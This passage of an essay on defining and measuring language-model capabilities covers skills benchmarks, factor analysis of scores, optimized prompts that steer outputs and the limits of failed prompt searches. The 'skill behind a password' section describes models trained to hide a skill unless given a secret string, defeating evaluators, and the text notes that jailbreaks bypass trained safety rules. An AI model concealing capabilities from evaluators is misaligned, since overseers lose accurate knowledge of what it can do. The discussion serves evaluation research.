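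To keep answers out of the skills, the benchmark's creators accepted only skills from public collections or contributors' earlier work, and used an automatic check to reject any that included a task's filenames, special numbers or expected outputs. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes skills from this benchmark that together almost spell out how to solve a task. It also reports that success rates fell when agents had to find suitable skills in a large collection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which comes with no skills of its own, finding and adapting skills still raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

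Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. For all three agents tested, the success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. If skills only reminded models of things they already knew, the models should have been able to write fairly good ones, so this result is some evidence that the human-written skills contained information the models lacked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. But some of the skills they did use contained confidently stated errors.

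### Whether a prompt reveals or teaches

In the mildest cases, worked examples just get a model to try the intended task, which it could already do. Harding and Sharadin contrast this with step-by-step prompting and connect it with a Bayesian picture of in-context learning, in which a model has many possible tasks available and each example rules some of them out. After "3 ◇ 4 = 8", the symbol could mean "add the numbers and then add one" or "multiply them and subtract four". A second example, "5 ◇ 2 = 8", leaves only the first meaning, since the other would give 6.

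Kalamang doesn't fit so well with the idea that examples work by getting a model to try. A model that has never been given the word "sor" can't work out that it means "fish" by trying harder. Harding and Sharadin say that examples get a model to try "amongst other things", which leaves room for examples that also supply facts.

One way to tell whether a prompt reveals a capability or teaches it is to check how much information about the task it contains. "Think step by step" is the same for every task, so it can't be teaching Kalamang or accountancy, but a 99,600-word grammar of Kalamang could teach the language. Skills fall in between, and their length is a poor guide to how much they teach. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a small model solved 26.7% of tasks with no skill, 42.5% with the original skill and 44.2% with a version shortened by a program.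 It solved only 29.2% with a version rewritten in a structured format. The margins of error are wide with 40 tasks, but the rewriting may have removed information the model needed.

For fine-tuning, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more exact measure. The model sees training examples one at a time. Before each update, they record how surprising the correct answer was to the model, in bits: an answer with a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of one quarter costs two. They then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

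$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on 1,000 training examples add up to 1,500 bits and the finished model averages one bit per new example, the excess is 500 bits. This is roughly the amount of information in the weights that helps with new examples. Random answers give an excess near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with anything else.

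A small excess that produces a large improvement suggests that the model mostly had the ability already. An evaluator could calculate a similar sum for a prompt by adding examples to it one at a time. Donoway and colleagues warn that the first examples may teach only the format of the answers, and that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty. Someone would also have to decide how many bits count as teaching, because the result is a matter of degree.

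One reason to distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one is that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more information. But if someone has already put a good manual online, copying it into a prompt takes very little effort.

Another test is whether the model succeeds when the prompt lacks something a speaker would know. Success on new sentences isn't enough, because a model can also achieve that with a good lesson in its prompt. A model that could already translate Kalamang could handle words missing from the book, but Gemini's scores rose and fell with the words in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues found a different result for Nepali, which has much more text online. Gemini scored 65.2 from Nepali into English with no reference material and 64.4 with a whole Nepali grammar in the prompt, so the grammar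 added almost nothing.

As with the table of sums, an evaluator could also change the text to check whether the model relies on it, for instance by swapping the words for "dog" and "fish" throughout the Kalamang material.

### The task, or learning the task

If the Kalamang material did teach the model, it isn't obvious which ability the model has. Under the existential definition, it can translate Kalamang as long as the book is in $B$. It may be more accurate to say that it can learn to translate a language from a text like this. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained that ability separately from knowledge of any particular language. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to translate several other languages with a dictionary, example sentences and grammar excerpts in the prompt, and rewarded it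 only for translation quality.

The model's training included no Kalamang. When the prompt only described the language and the task, its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 14.7 before training to 16.9 after. With the reference material, it rose from 25.6 to 34.6. These scores ignore word order, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Training made the model much better at using reference material but added very little knowledge of Kalamang to its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations instead improved results on the languages in the training data, even without reference material, but lowered the average score across five unfamiliar languages from 18 to 9.

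Knowing a language differs from being able to learn it from a text, and a list could reflect that difference. One entry for learning from reference material would replace a separate entry for every language with a suitable dictionary and grammar, and Aycock and colleagues note that more than half of the world's languages have both. But the new entry would have to specify which kinds of text the model can learn from, how long the texts can be and how complicated the rules can get. The experiments with invented languages show that these factors matter a lot.

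A list can also miss capabilities that depend on prompts nobody has written yet. Suppose someone writes a guide next year that enables today's model to repair a rare make of pump. If $B$ includes every possible text, the model already has this capability, but nobody could put it on this year's list without guessing what the guide would contain and that it would work.

### A few factors instead of a list

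Psychologists study human abilities without listing everything a person can do. They look for a few underlying factors that explain why people who do well on some tests also do well on others. If something similar holds for language models, researchers could use a few numbers to predict a model's performance on many tasks without needing a full list of its capabilities.

The method is called factor analysis. In an invented example, four models take four tests:

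| Model | Algebra | Coding | History | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 40 | 42 | 70 | 52 |
| D | 70 | 66 | 90 | 78 |

These 16 scores come from two numbers per model, $r$ and $k$. The algebra score is $50 + 10r$, coding is $50 + 8r$, history is $50 + 10k$ and physics is $50 + 6r + 4k$. Model A, for instance, has $r = 3$ and $k = 1$, which gives 72 in physics. If a fifth model gets 90 in algebra and 40 in history, its $r$ must be 4 and its $k$ must be −1, so the formulas predict 82 in coding and 70 in physics before it takes either test.

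In practice, an analyst has only the scores and works backwards to the factors. The general formula for model $m$ on test $t$ is

$$x_{m,t} = a_t + b_t r_m + c_t k_m + e_{m,t}$$

where $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ belong to the test and $e_{m,t}$ is whatever the factors fail to explain. It is tempting to call $r$ reasoning and $k$ knowledge, but the names aren't in the data. The same scores fit equally well if the two factors are $r + k$ and $r - k$.

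This works well on real models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the possible scores available. In the parts of the data with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them with two factors, the median error was 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release plus five of its own scores, and the median error was 4.8 points.

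Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite one that found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, and another in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The number depends at least partly on which models and tests go into the analysis, so the factors are not a settled list of basic abilities.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors found in earlier studies are often proxies for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if a method ignores size, the factor it extracts tends to reflect size but be labeled general ability. In Kearns's own model, size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, which also include measurement error. This model predicted results on benchmarks it had not been fitted to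 better than an existing method that extracts factors from scores and relates them to size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also reports that its factors carry over to unseen datasets.

These results make a complete list less necessary for some purposes. Someone choosing between two general-purpose models may be satisfied with a prediction that is usually within five points. But a new task has no $a$, $b$ or $c$ until some models have been tested on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, so most of their predictions fill in a model's missing score on a benchmark where other models already have scores. Nobody could have included Kalamang translation in such a table before Tanzer and colleagues built a test for it.

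Factors also describe only differences between models. If every model in the table can copy out a paragraph perfectly, copying is certainly a capability, but it contributes nothing to any factor because the scores don't vary. A task that every model has failed so far contributes nothing for the same reason.

An individual model can also have a weakness that doesn't show in its other scores. Li, Yuan and Xu continued a model's training, and it improved on nearly every benchmark, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell by 47%. Two factors estimated from the other benchmarks would probably have predicted a rise. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training set-up had prevented it from learning when to stop. After they corrected the mistake, using the same training data, its BBH score rose from 25 to 66.

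The public scores also come from a mixture of prompts, scaffolds and budgets, and the table keeps one standard setting for each model. The row for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, can hold only one of its two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method predicts the score to expect from this public record, not the result of a controlled test. It also doesn't predict the best score that any prompt could get.

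Models that look similar without help can also differ in how much they learn from a text. Li and colleagues tested models with and without skills. Without skills, GLM 5.1 succeeded on 32.7% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 41.1%. With the same skills and scaffold, GLM 5.1 reached 58.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.2%. A factor estimated from the scores without skills would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for tasks with skills.

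## Why failing to find a prompt does not prove inability

Suppose an evaluator tries 500 prompts on a model and they all fail. Under the existential definition, one success would have shown that the model can do the task, but 500 failures don't show that it can't. The argument for this asymmetry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is unable to do a task only if it fails under every condition in $B$.
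2. $B$ contains too many conditions to test.
3. Results under tested conditions don't safely predict results under untested ones.
4. So tests can show that a model has an ability, but they can't establish that it lacks one.

The first premise follows from the definition. If being able means that some member of $B$ reaches the threshold, then being unable means that none does:

$$\forall\, b \in B : \; s(M,b,T) < \tau$$

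The second depends on what is in $B$. If $B$ contains only three prompts, an evaluator can run each of them many times and settle the question. The argument is about larger sets, such as the set of all texts someone could type.

### Counting the prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 choices for each position in a prompt. The number of prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long is therefore

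$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

Testing every 1,000-token prompt at a billion prompts a second would take more than $10^{4{,}983}$ years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be $10^{1{,}000}$ prompts to test.

A model with a fixed context length accepts a finite number of different inputs, and if its output also has a maximum length, every run ends. In principle, someone could therefore check the claim that no prompt works, much as they could work out every possible game of chess.

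A scaffold with unbounded external memory makes the number of conditions to test infinite. Suppose the scaffold lets a model write notes to a disk that never fills up and read them back later. The disk could start with any amount of text on it, and a single run could go on forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If the model and its disk can together run any program, an evaluator who has waited a year for an answer may have no way of knowing whether one is coming. A time limit makes the testing finite again, because it ends every run and limits how much of the disk the model can read.

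### From tested prompts to untested ones

Nobody has an ordering of prompts in which failure with one would guarantee failure with a class of others. Engineers have a similar ordering for loads on a bridge. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so they can test it with a heavy load instead of every possible combination of lorries.

If a model's behaviour on each input were unrelated to its behaviour on any other, testing it on some inputs would reveal nothing about the rest. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. When inputs are so varied that none ever recurs, no finite number of tests reduces the worst-case error.

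Rewording a question usually changes a model's average score by only a few points, so an evaluator who has tried 20 ordinary wordings can make a good guess about the scores for the next 20. Such a guess is much less reliable for prompts that look nothing like the tested ones, and some very odd prompts have large effects.

### Reachable outputs

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied such prompts with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, towards a desired state. In their set-up, some text $x_0$ is already in place, and a controller may put a prompt $u$ in front of it. The reachable output set of $x_0$ contains every output that some prompt would produce:

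$$R(x_0) = \{\, y : \exists\, u \text{ such that the model outputs } y \text{ after } u + x_0 \,\}$$

Writing $R^k(x_0)$ means that the prompt can have at most $k$ tokens. The researchers then take a collection of starting texts, each with a target output, and call the model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that collection if

$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\} \le \epsilon$$

If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach 97 of 100 targets, the model is controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$.

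The experiments tested three models that were open at the time, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, each set to always output its top-scoring token. The main experiment used 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the target was the token that came next in the passage. The longer prompts were found with an optimizer that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Other researchers had already used this optimizer to produce jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Falcon-7b.

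| Target token | Share reached with up to ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | 97.2% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking, from most to least likely | 46.4% |

For all three models, the search found a prompt that produced the actual next token at least 97% of the time, and one that produced a given token from the 75 most likely at least 85% of the time. Some of the tokens that Falcon-7b had ranked as least likely became its top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens for which the search succeeded, a token's original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be.

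This supports the premise about untested conditions. Adding four tokens to the prompt could make a model output a token that a tester might reasonably have ruled out because its probability was tiny.

The 46.4% figure also illustrates the problem. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts, and the search tried only a tiny fraction of them. The other 53.6% of targets may be out of reach, or the search may have missed the prompts that reach them.

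### Reaching a token and doing a task

Suppose the starting text is "23 + 34 =" and a program searches for a prompt that makes the model continue with "57". It would probably find one, but it could probably also find one for "58", since both are likely to be among the model's top choices. The program is given the target answer in advance, so its success shows that prompts can steer the model, but it is very weak evidence that the model can add.

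The study also used a separate prompt for each starting text. The existential definition requires one set of conditions that works across all the queries, which is much harder to find. The targets were single tokens, while a translation or a computer program needs hundreds in the right order. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to later work.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary requests in *GenCtrl*. They asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and scored the result with a separate program. If the story was too formal or too informal, they told the model so in the next message. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Larger models did better, though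 a Qwen model with 14 billion weights still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random.

Cheng and colleagues call this kind of control "fragile". Their findings don't contradict the 97%, because their prompts came from templates that a person might write, while the other study let an optimizer pick any string of tokens for each target.

They also calculate how many prompts to sample before drawing a negative conclusion. Suppose the possible outputs fall into $N$ groups, and a random prompt from some chosen distribution leads to a certain group with probability $p$. The chance that $m$ prompts all miss that group is $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of $N$ such groups is at most $N(1-p)^m$, and keeping this below $\delta$ requires

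$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With ten groups, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 104 prompts. If a group hasn't appeared by then, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 prompts from that distribution lead to it.

This guarantee is more useful when the prompts come from known use. But it doesn't cover a prompt that would turn up once in a billion samples, and someone who already knows that prompt can type it. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't transfer to a different distribution of inputs.

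### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Every successful search gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the best prompt so far scores 72%, the best possible score is at least 72%. Showing that the model can't reach 80% requires an upper bound below 80%, which has to come from an argument about all prompts.

Bhargava and colleagues prove one for a single layer of self-attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. The text already in place pushes the layer's output in some direction. Part of that push may point away from the target, and the prompt has to cancel that part. Each prompt token can cancel only a limited amount, $\gamma$, which depends on the weights, the existing text and the maximum size of the token vectors. The target is therefore unreachable with $k$ prompt tokens if

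$$\lVert Y_{\perp} \rVert > k\gamma$$

where $Y_{\perp}$ is the part of the push that needs cancelling. If its size is 12 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, no prompt of 23 tokens or fewer can work, and nobody has to test any of them. At 24 tokens, the theorem no longer rules anything out.

*When control meets large language models* (2026) describes the two approaches as complementary, with optimized prompts giving the lower bound and theory giving the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is currently very wide. For a task like translating a contract, usually the only upper bound available is 100%. The theorem applies to an exact internal output of one layer, but a language model has many layers with other operations between them, and an evaluator cares about words. Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to larger parts of the network as an open problem.

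### What a prompt could do in principle

Upper bounds are hard to find partly because prompts can, in theory, be extremely powerful. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any accuracy, given the right prefix. A prefix is a list of numerical vectors inserted directly into the network. It can do everything an ordinary prompt can do, and more.

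The prefix works like a table with smoothing. It stores a number of points $a_k$ and a value $v_k$ for each. For an input $x$, the head returns a weighted average of the values, in which nearby points count for more:

$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot a_k}\, v_k}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot a_k}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how fast a point's influence falls off with distance. As a rough example, a prefix for squaring numbers might store 100 for the input 10 and 121 for the input 11. For an input of 10.4, the head would return a value between 100 and 121, and adding more points would make that value more accurate.

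The stored values are the correct answers at the stored points, so whoever writes the prefix must already know the function, just as someone who puts all 8,100 sums in a prompt must already know the sums. If $B$ contained every possible prefix, this one attention head could do everything the theorem covers.

In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) acknowledges that this result is far from real models. He and his colleagues constructed the head's weights by hand instead of training them. The prefixes may also have to be impractically long. For inputs on the lowest-dimensional sphere that the theorem covers, the bound on their length grows as $\epsilon^{-378}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$, or about $6 \times 10^{113}$. A better proof might lower the bound a lot. It is still unknown whether models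 trained on internet text are universal in this sense.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) later removed the need for hand-built weights. It proved that a single attention layer with random weights can almost always be prompted to approximate functions from a broad class of fairly smooth ones. As in the earlier work, the prompts are lists of vectors that encode sample values of the function, but they are far shorter. For the smoothest functions in the class and inputs with eight dimensions, halving the error bound still takes roughly 32 times as many vectors.

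A random network has learned nothing, so it would be strange to credit it with all these abilities. The result reflects the prompt writer's abilities more than the network's. In practice, it matters mainly to people who have downloaded a model's weights, since nobody can type such vectors into a chatbot.

Similarly, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some transformer of finite size can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt.

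These theorems show either that suitable weights exist or that random weights suffice when the prompt consists of vectors. They don't show that a commercial model can do any particular task when prompted in words. But they do refute one argument for inability, that fixed weights must limit a model to a small set of behaviours whatever the prompt.

### A skill behind a password

A model with a secret password is a harder case for evaluators because the skill certainly exists. Suppose a developer takes a model that writes good code and trains it to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a certain string of 12 random letters and digits. The prompt with the password is one of the conditions in $B$, and the model succeeds reliably with it, so the model can write good code under the existential definition.

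An evaluator who doesn't know the password may never find this out. There are $62^{12}$ possible passwords, or about $3 \times 10^{21}$, and trying all of them at 1,000 a second would take about 100 billion years. If a password with 11 correct characters works no better than one with none, the evaluator can't tell when a guess is close.

Harding and Sharadin's test of trying doesn't help much either. The locked model's code changes when the task changes but stays much the same when only the wording changes, so the model appears to be trying but not very good. The evaluator would therefore count its failures as genuine.

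If a model shows a skill only when given a password, it seems better to say that the model has the skill and that most people can't access it. Some people may feel that the definition gives the wrong answer here, since a skill nobody can find is useless, but the developer can use this one, and so can anyone who learns the password.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models with skills hidden behind passwords to test how well elicitation works. They then tried to recover the skills without the passwords. Prompting worked in some cases but not others, and fine-tuning was the most reliable method. A skill that returns after a little fine-tuning was probably in the original weights, so fine-tuning can expose abilities that no prompt search has found. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the evaluator is then testing a different model, which may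 have learned the skill during fine-tuning.

### Proofs that no prompt will work

Inability can still be proved without relying on tests, most simply from limits on what a model can read and write. If a model accepts 8,000 tokens and has no scaffold, it can't distinguish a pair of identical 50,000-token contracts from a pair that differs only after the part it receives. It gets the same input in both cases, so its answers have the same probabilities, and it can't average better than 50% on an equal mix of the two. If no token in the vocabulary holds more than three digits, a model that may write only 1,000 tokens can't print a 4,000-digit number. A scaffold that passes text in pieces would get around both limits, so these proofs are about a particular $B$.

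Computation also limits what a prompt can elicit. A model performs a limited number of operations per token, so a cap on tokens also caps the total number of operations. If a task needs more than that, no prompt can make the model carry them all out. But it is hard to show how many operations a task needs, because there may be a shortcut, or the model may have memorized the answer in training.

A counting argument gives a broader result. Suppose a test has 20,000 yes-or-no questions, and a model that always takes its top token must answer all of them after the same 1,000-token prompt. Each prompt produces one pattern of answers, so there are at most $10^{5{,}000}$ patterns. There are $2^{20{,}000}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{6{,}020}$, so the model can produce fewer than one in $10^{1{,}000}$ of them, whatever its weights. For nearly every pattern, then, no prompt of that length will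 work. But nearly all these patterns look like random lists of answers that nobody would ask for, and an evaluator can't use the proof to determine whether the correct answers to 20,000 medical questions are among the patterns the model can produce.

The way attention works also limits what a prompt can do. Petrov shows that text placed before a question can't change the relative amounts of attention a layer gives to the question's words. If a layer gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, a prefix that takes half of the total leaves them with 30% and 15%, which is still two to one. In his experiments with small models, prefixes failed to teach tasks that needed a new attention pattern, while fine-tuning succeeded.

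He first took this as a sign that prompting was fundamentally limited, and looked for two functions that no single transformer could perform with different prompts. He found none, and instead proved the universality result. The two findings are compatible because the words of the question can still attend to the prompt, where the answers are stored, so the limit on one mechanism didn't limit the overall task.

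A different kind of limit comes from the user's input. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat language as a channel with limited capacity. In their example, a patient's pain has an exact severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Severities of 0.41 and 0.49 both become a 5. If they call for different treatment, no model can choose correctly from the number alone. The best it can do is assume 0.45, with a typical error of about 0.03, and more training data won't reduce that error.

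The conclusion that language models can't be universal problem solvers through prompting alone is right for tasks that a user can't fully put into the prompt, but it concerns what the model is told more than what it can do. A patient could describe a pain more precisely, and a request to add 23 and 34 already contains all the information needed. The limit doesn't apply to the universality theorems because they allow prompts of any length, written by someone who knows the function to be computed.

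Mguni and colleagues describe a second limit, which comes from safety rules. If a system may never put the probability that a patient needs urgent care above 60%, it will be wrong about a patient for whom the right figure is 90%. This limit applies only if no prompt can get around the rule, and jailbreaks show that prompts can often get around rules that developers train into a model.

### When failure is good evidence

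People have proved very few of the claims of inability that they care about. Most of these claims rest on failed attempts, which are evidence even though they aren't proof. Nobody has tested $10^{5{,}000}$ prompts on a small chatbot from 2019, but it is reasonable to be confident that it can't design a working jet engine.

How much a failed search shows depends on how likely it was to succeed if the model had the ability. Call that chance $r$, and let $\pi$ be the probability the evaluator gave to the ability beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failed search is

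$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{search failed}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r}$$

Suppose the evaluator starts out 50% confident that a working prompt exists. If the search would find an existing prompt nine times out of ten, failure lowers that probability to 9%. If it would find one only two times out of ten, failure lowers the probability only to 44%.

Several failed searches are stronger evidence than one, provided the searches differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. If five independent searches all fail, the probability that the model has the ability drops to about 3%. But if the five are variations on the same idea, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case they count as one search, and the probability is still 33%. So it helps to use different teams, scaffolds and budgets, and 500 failed rewordings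 of one prompt are much weaker evidence than 500 independent failures. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts on 56 open Erdős conjectures are decent evidence that it couldn't solve most of them with those set-ups and budgets. They are weaker evidence about what it could do with a very different scaffold.

The weak point in this calculation is $r$, which people usually have to guess. They have often guessed too high, judging by how much new scaffolds and larger budgets have raised the scores of existing models. It is better to estimate $r$ by hiding skills in a similar model, running the same search and counting how many it finds. If it finds 18 of 20, an $r$ of around 90% is plausible, at least for skills that resemble the hidden ones. An ability that needs an unusual prompt but was not deliberately hidden may be harder or easier to find.

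If a skill is locked behind a good password, $r$ is practically zero for any search that relies on prompts, so the formula returns the probability the evaluator started with, however many prompts have failed. An evaluator who suspects such a lock therefore learns almost nothing about it from more prompts, and would do better to examine how the developer trained the model or to try fine-tuning. Evaluators can still learn a lot from a failed search if they have good reason to think the developer hasn't locked the model.

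## Defining capability by typical use

Under the typical-use definition, a model's capability is its average performance over the prompts people send it in ordinary use. Nobody can test every possible prompt, but a developer can estimate this average from a random sample of those prompts. A prompt that nobody sends doesn't affect the average, so evaluators don't need to search for it.

They do need a usage distribution $D$, which gives the share of ordinary use that each combination of a query $q$ and conditions $b$ makes up. The model's score is then

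$$\bar{s}_D(M) = \sum_{q,\,b} D(q,b)\; s(M,b,q)$$

where $s(M,b,q)$ is its success rate on that query under those conditions. The existential definition instead takes the maximum over $b$.

In the earlier invented example, a model multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 40% of the time with a bare question, 72% with a request to write out its steps, and 91% with solved examples as well. If 70% of users type the bare question, 25% ask for steps and 5% add examples, the average is

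$$0.70 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 72\% + 0.05 \times 91\% \approx 50.6\%$$

At a threshold of 80%, the model can multiply under the existential definition but not under the typical-use definition. If every user switched to the prompt with examples, the average would rise to 91% without any change to the weights.

Engineers used "capability" in a related sense before chatbots became common. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022), Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues describe a capability as a detailed specification of how a model should behave, such as recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs. They measure it by the failure rate on suitable examples, because people expect a trained model to make some mistakes.

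### Maximum and typical performance in people

Psychologists have made a similar distinction since the mid-twentieth century. Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers give job applicants into tests of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic exam, and tests of typical performance. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, quote his statement that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". An example is whether an employee stays courteous in her daily work when she isn't on her best behaviour.

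In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to job performance. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to sustain the effort only for a short time. Typical performance is what they do over a long period when they aren't thinking about evaluation and nobody has told them to try hard.

The 1988 study compared supermarket cashiers' everyday scanning with their scanning in short timed tests. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) report in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that the two measures "correlate only slightly", so the fastest cashiers in a timed test were often not the fastest on an ordinary shift. Later research on various jobs found a higher average correlation, about 0.42, but even then one measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the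 other. Some of the gap may come from differences in how researchers measure the two kinds of performance. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's warning that field studies generally fail to measure both in the same way and at the same time.

The usual explanation for the gap between typical and maximum performance is motivation. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this on 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up computer prices on two retailers' websites. Another eight left, mostly because they found the task boring. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students tried harder, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on differences in effort.

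Cascio and Aguinis point out that hiring tests usually capture maximum performance, while supervisors' ratings capture typical performance, which may partly explain why the tests predict the ratings imperfectly. A company has the same problem if it picks a model by its best published score and then lets its staff prompt it however they like. The closest measurement of this for language models is the weak agreement between rankings under default prompts and rankings under optimized ones, though default prompts aren't the same as typical use.

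The comparison with people is limited. A cashier's typical performance depends on how hard she chooses to work, but much of the gap between a model's best and average scores comes from the prompts its users write, so the typical-use score partly measures those users.

### Where a usage distribution comes from

The most direct source is a sample of conversations from an existing service's logs. For a new product, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) suggests collecting inputs in a small beta test. Surveys can reach people whose conversations the developer isn't allowed to read, but people are unlikely to remember exactly what they typed, and few would admit in a survey that they had asked for help with a crime.

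OpenAI's 2026 figures on the coding agents its staff use are an example of a usage study. OpenAI's researchers are probably better than most people at using these agents, so the same agents might succeed less often at another company.

Logs don't fully cover users or tasks. People who try the model, get a bad answer and leave contribute only a few conversations, so average performance in the logs can rise just because they left. The developer has no logs from people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Logs also can't include tasks that nobody has yet thought to give a model.

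The result also depends on whether the average is over messages or over people. Suppose one expert sends 900 messages and gets a good answer 95% of the time, while 100 beginners send one message each and get a good answer half the time. The average over messages is 90.5%, and the average over people is 50.4%. The average over people is a better guide to what a new customer should expect.

A usage log rarely shows whether an answer was right. It contains what the user typed and what the model replied, and a user may thank the model for a wrong answer. Someone still has to define what counts as success and check the sampled answers against it, which is much harder for ordinary conversations than for benchmark questions.

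The average also changes over time as usage changes. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for systems that serve models. At those rates, a team would average 68% if four fifths of its requests were for monitoring and the rest were for writing code, and 36% if the proportions were reversed.

The average can fall while a model gets better at every kind of request. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and the model succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for an average of 78%. A new version succeeds on 95% and 50%, so people trust it with harder work, and the share of hard requests rises to 60%. The average drops to 68%. A typical-use claim should therefore include a date and a description of the users, and comparing two models requires the same $D$ for both.

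### What a random sample can rule out

The main advantage of the typical-use definition is that sampling can put an upper bound on the model's average success rate as well as a lower one. If an evaluator draws 1,000 uses at random and the model succeeds in 720, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the average is below 80%. Under the existential definition, the same 1,000 tests would give only a lower bound, because an untested prompt might work better.

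There is a simple rule for the case where the model never succeeds. If each use succeeds with probability $p$, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of no success in $n$ independent uses falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if there are no successes in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound takes about 4,600 trials.

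The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and in log data they often aren't. If 3,000 messages come from 30 people who each kept asking the same thing, the evaluator has closer to 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10%. Even with 3,000 independent trials, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% if the program that looks for successes misses half of them.

An upper bound of 0.1% still allows a million successes in a billion uses. A model that succeeded that rarely would be useless for helping with tax returns, but a million working recipes for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe. To lower the bound to one success in a billion uses, an evaluator would need three billion trials without a success.

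### The cost of many settings

A single average may not be enough for a model that hospitals, law firms and schools all use, because each wants to know how well the model works in its own setting. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) works out how many tests it takes to find this out.

Estimating one success rate to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. For $m$ settings with nothing in common, Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator needs on the order of

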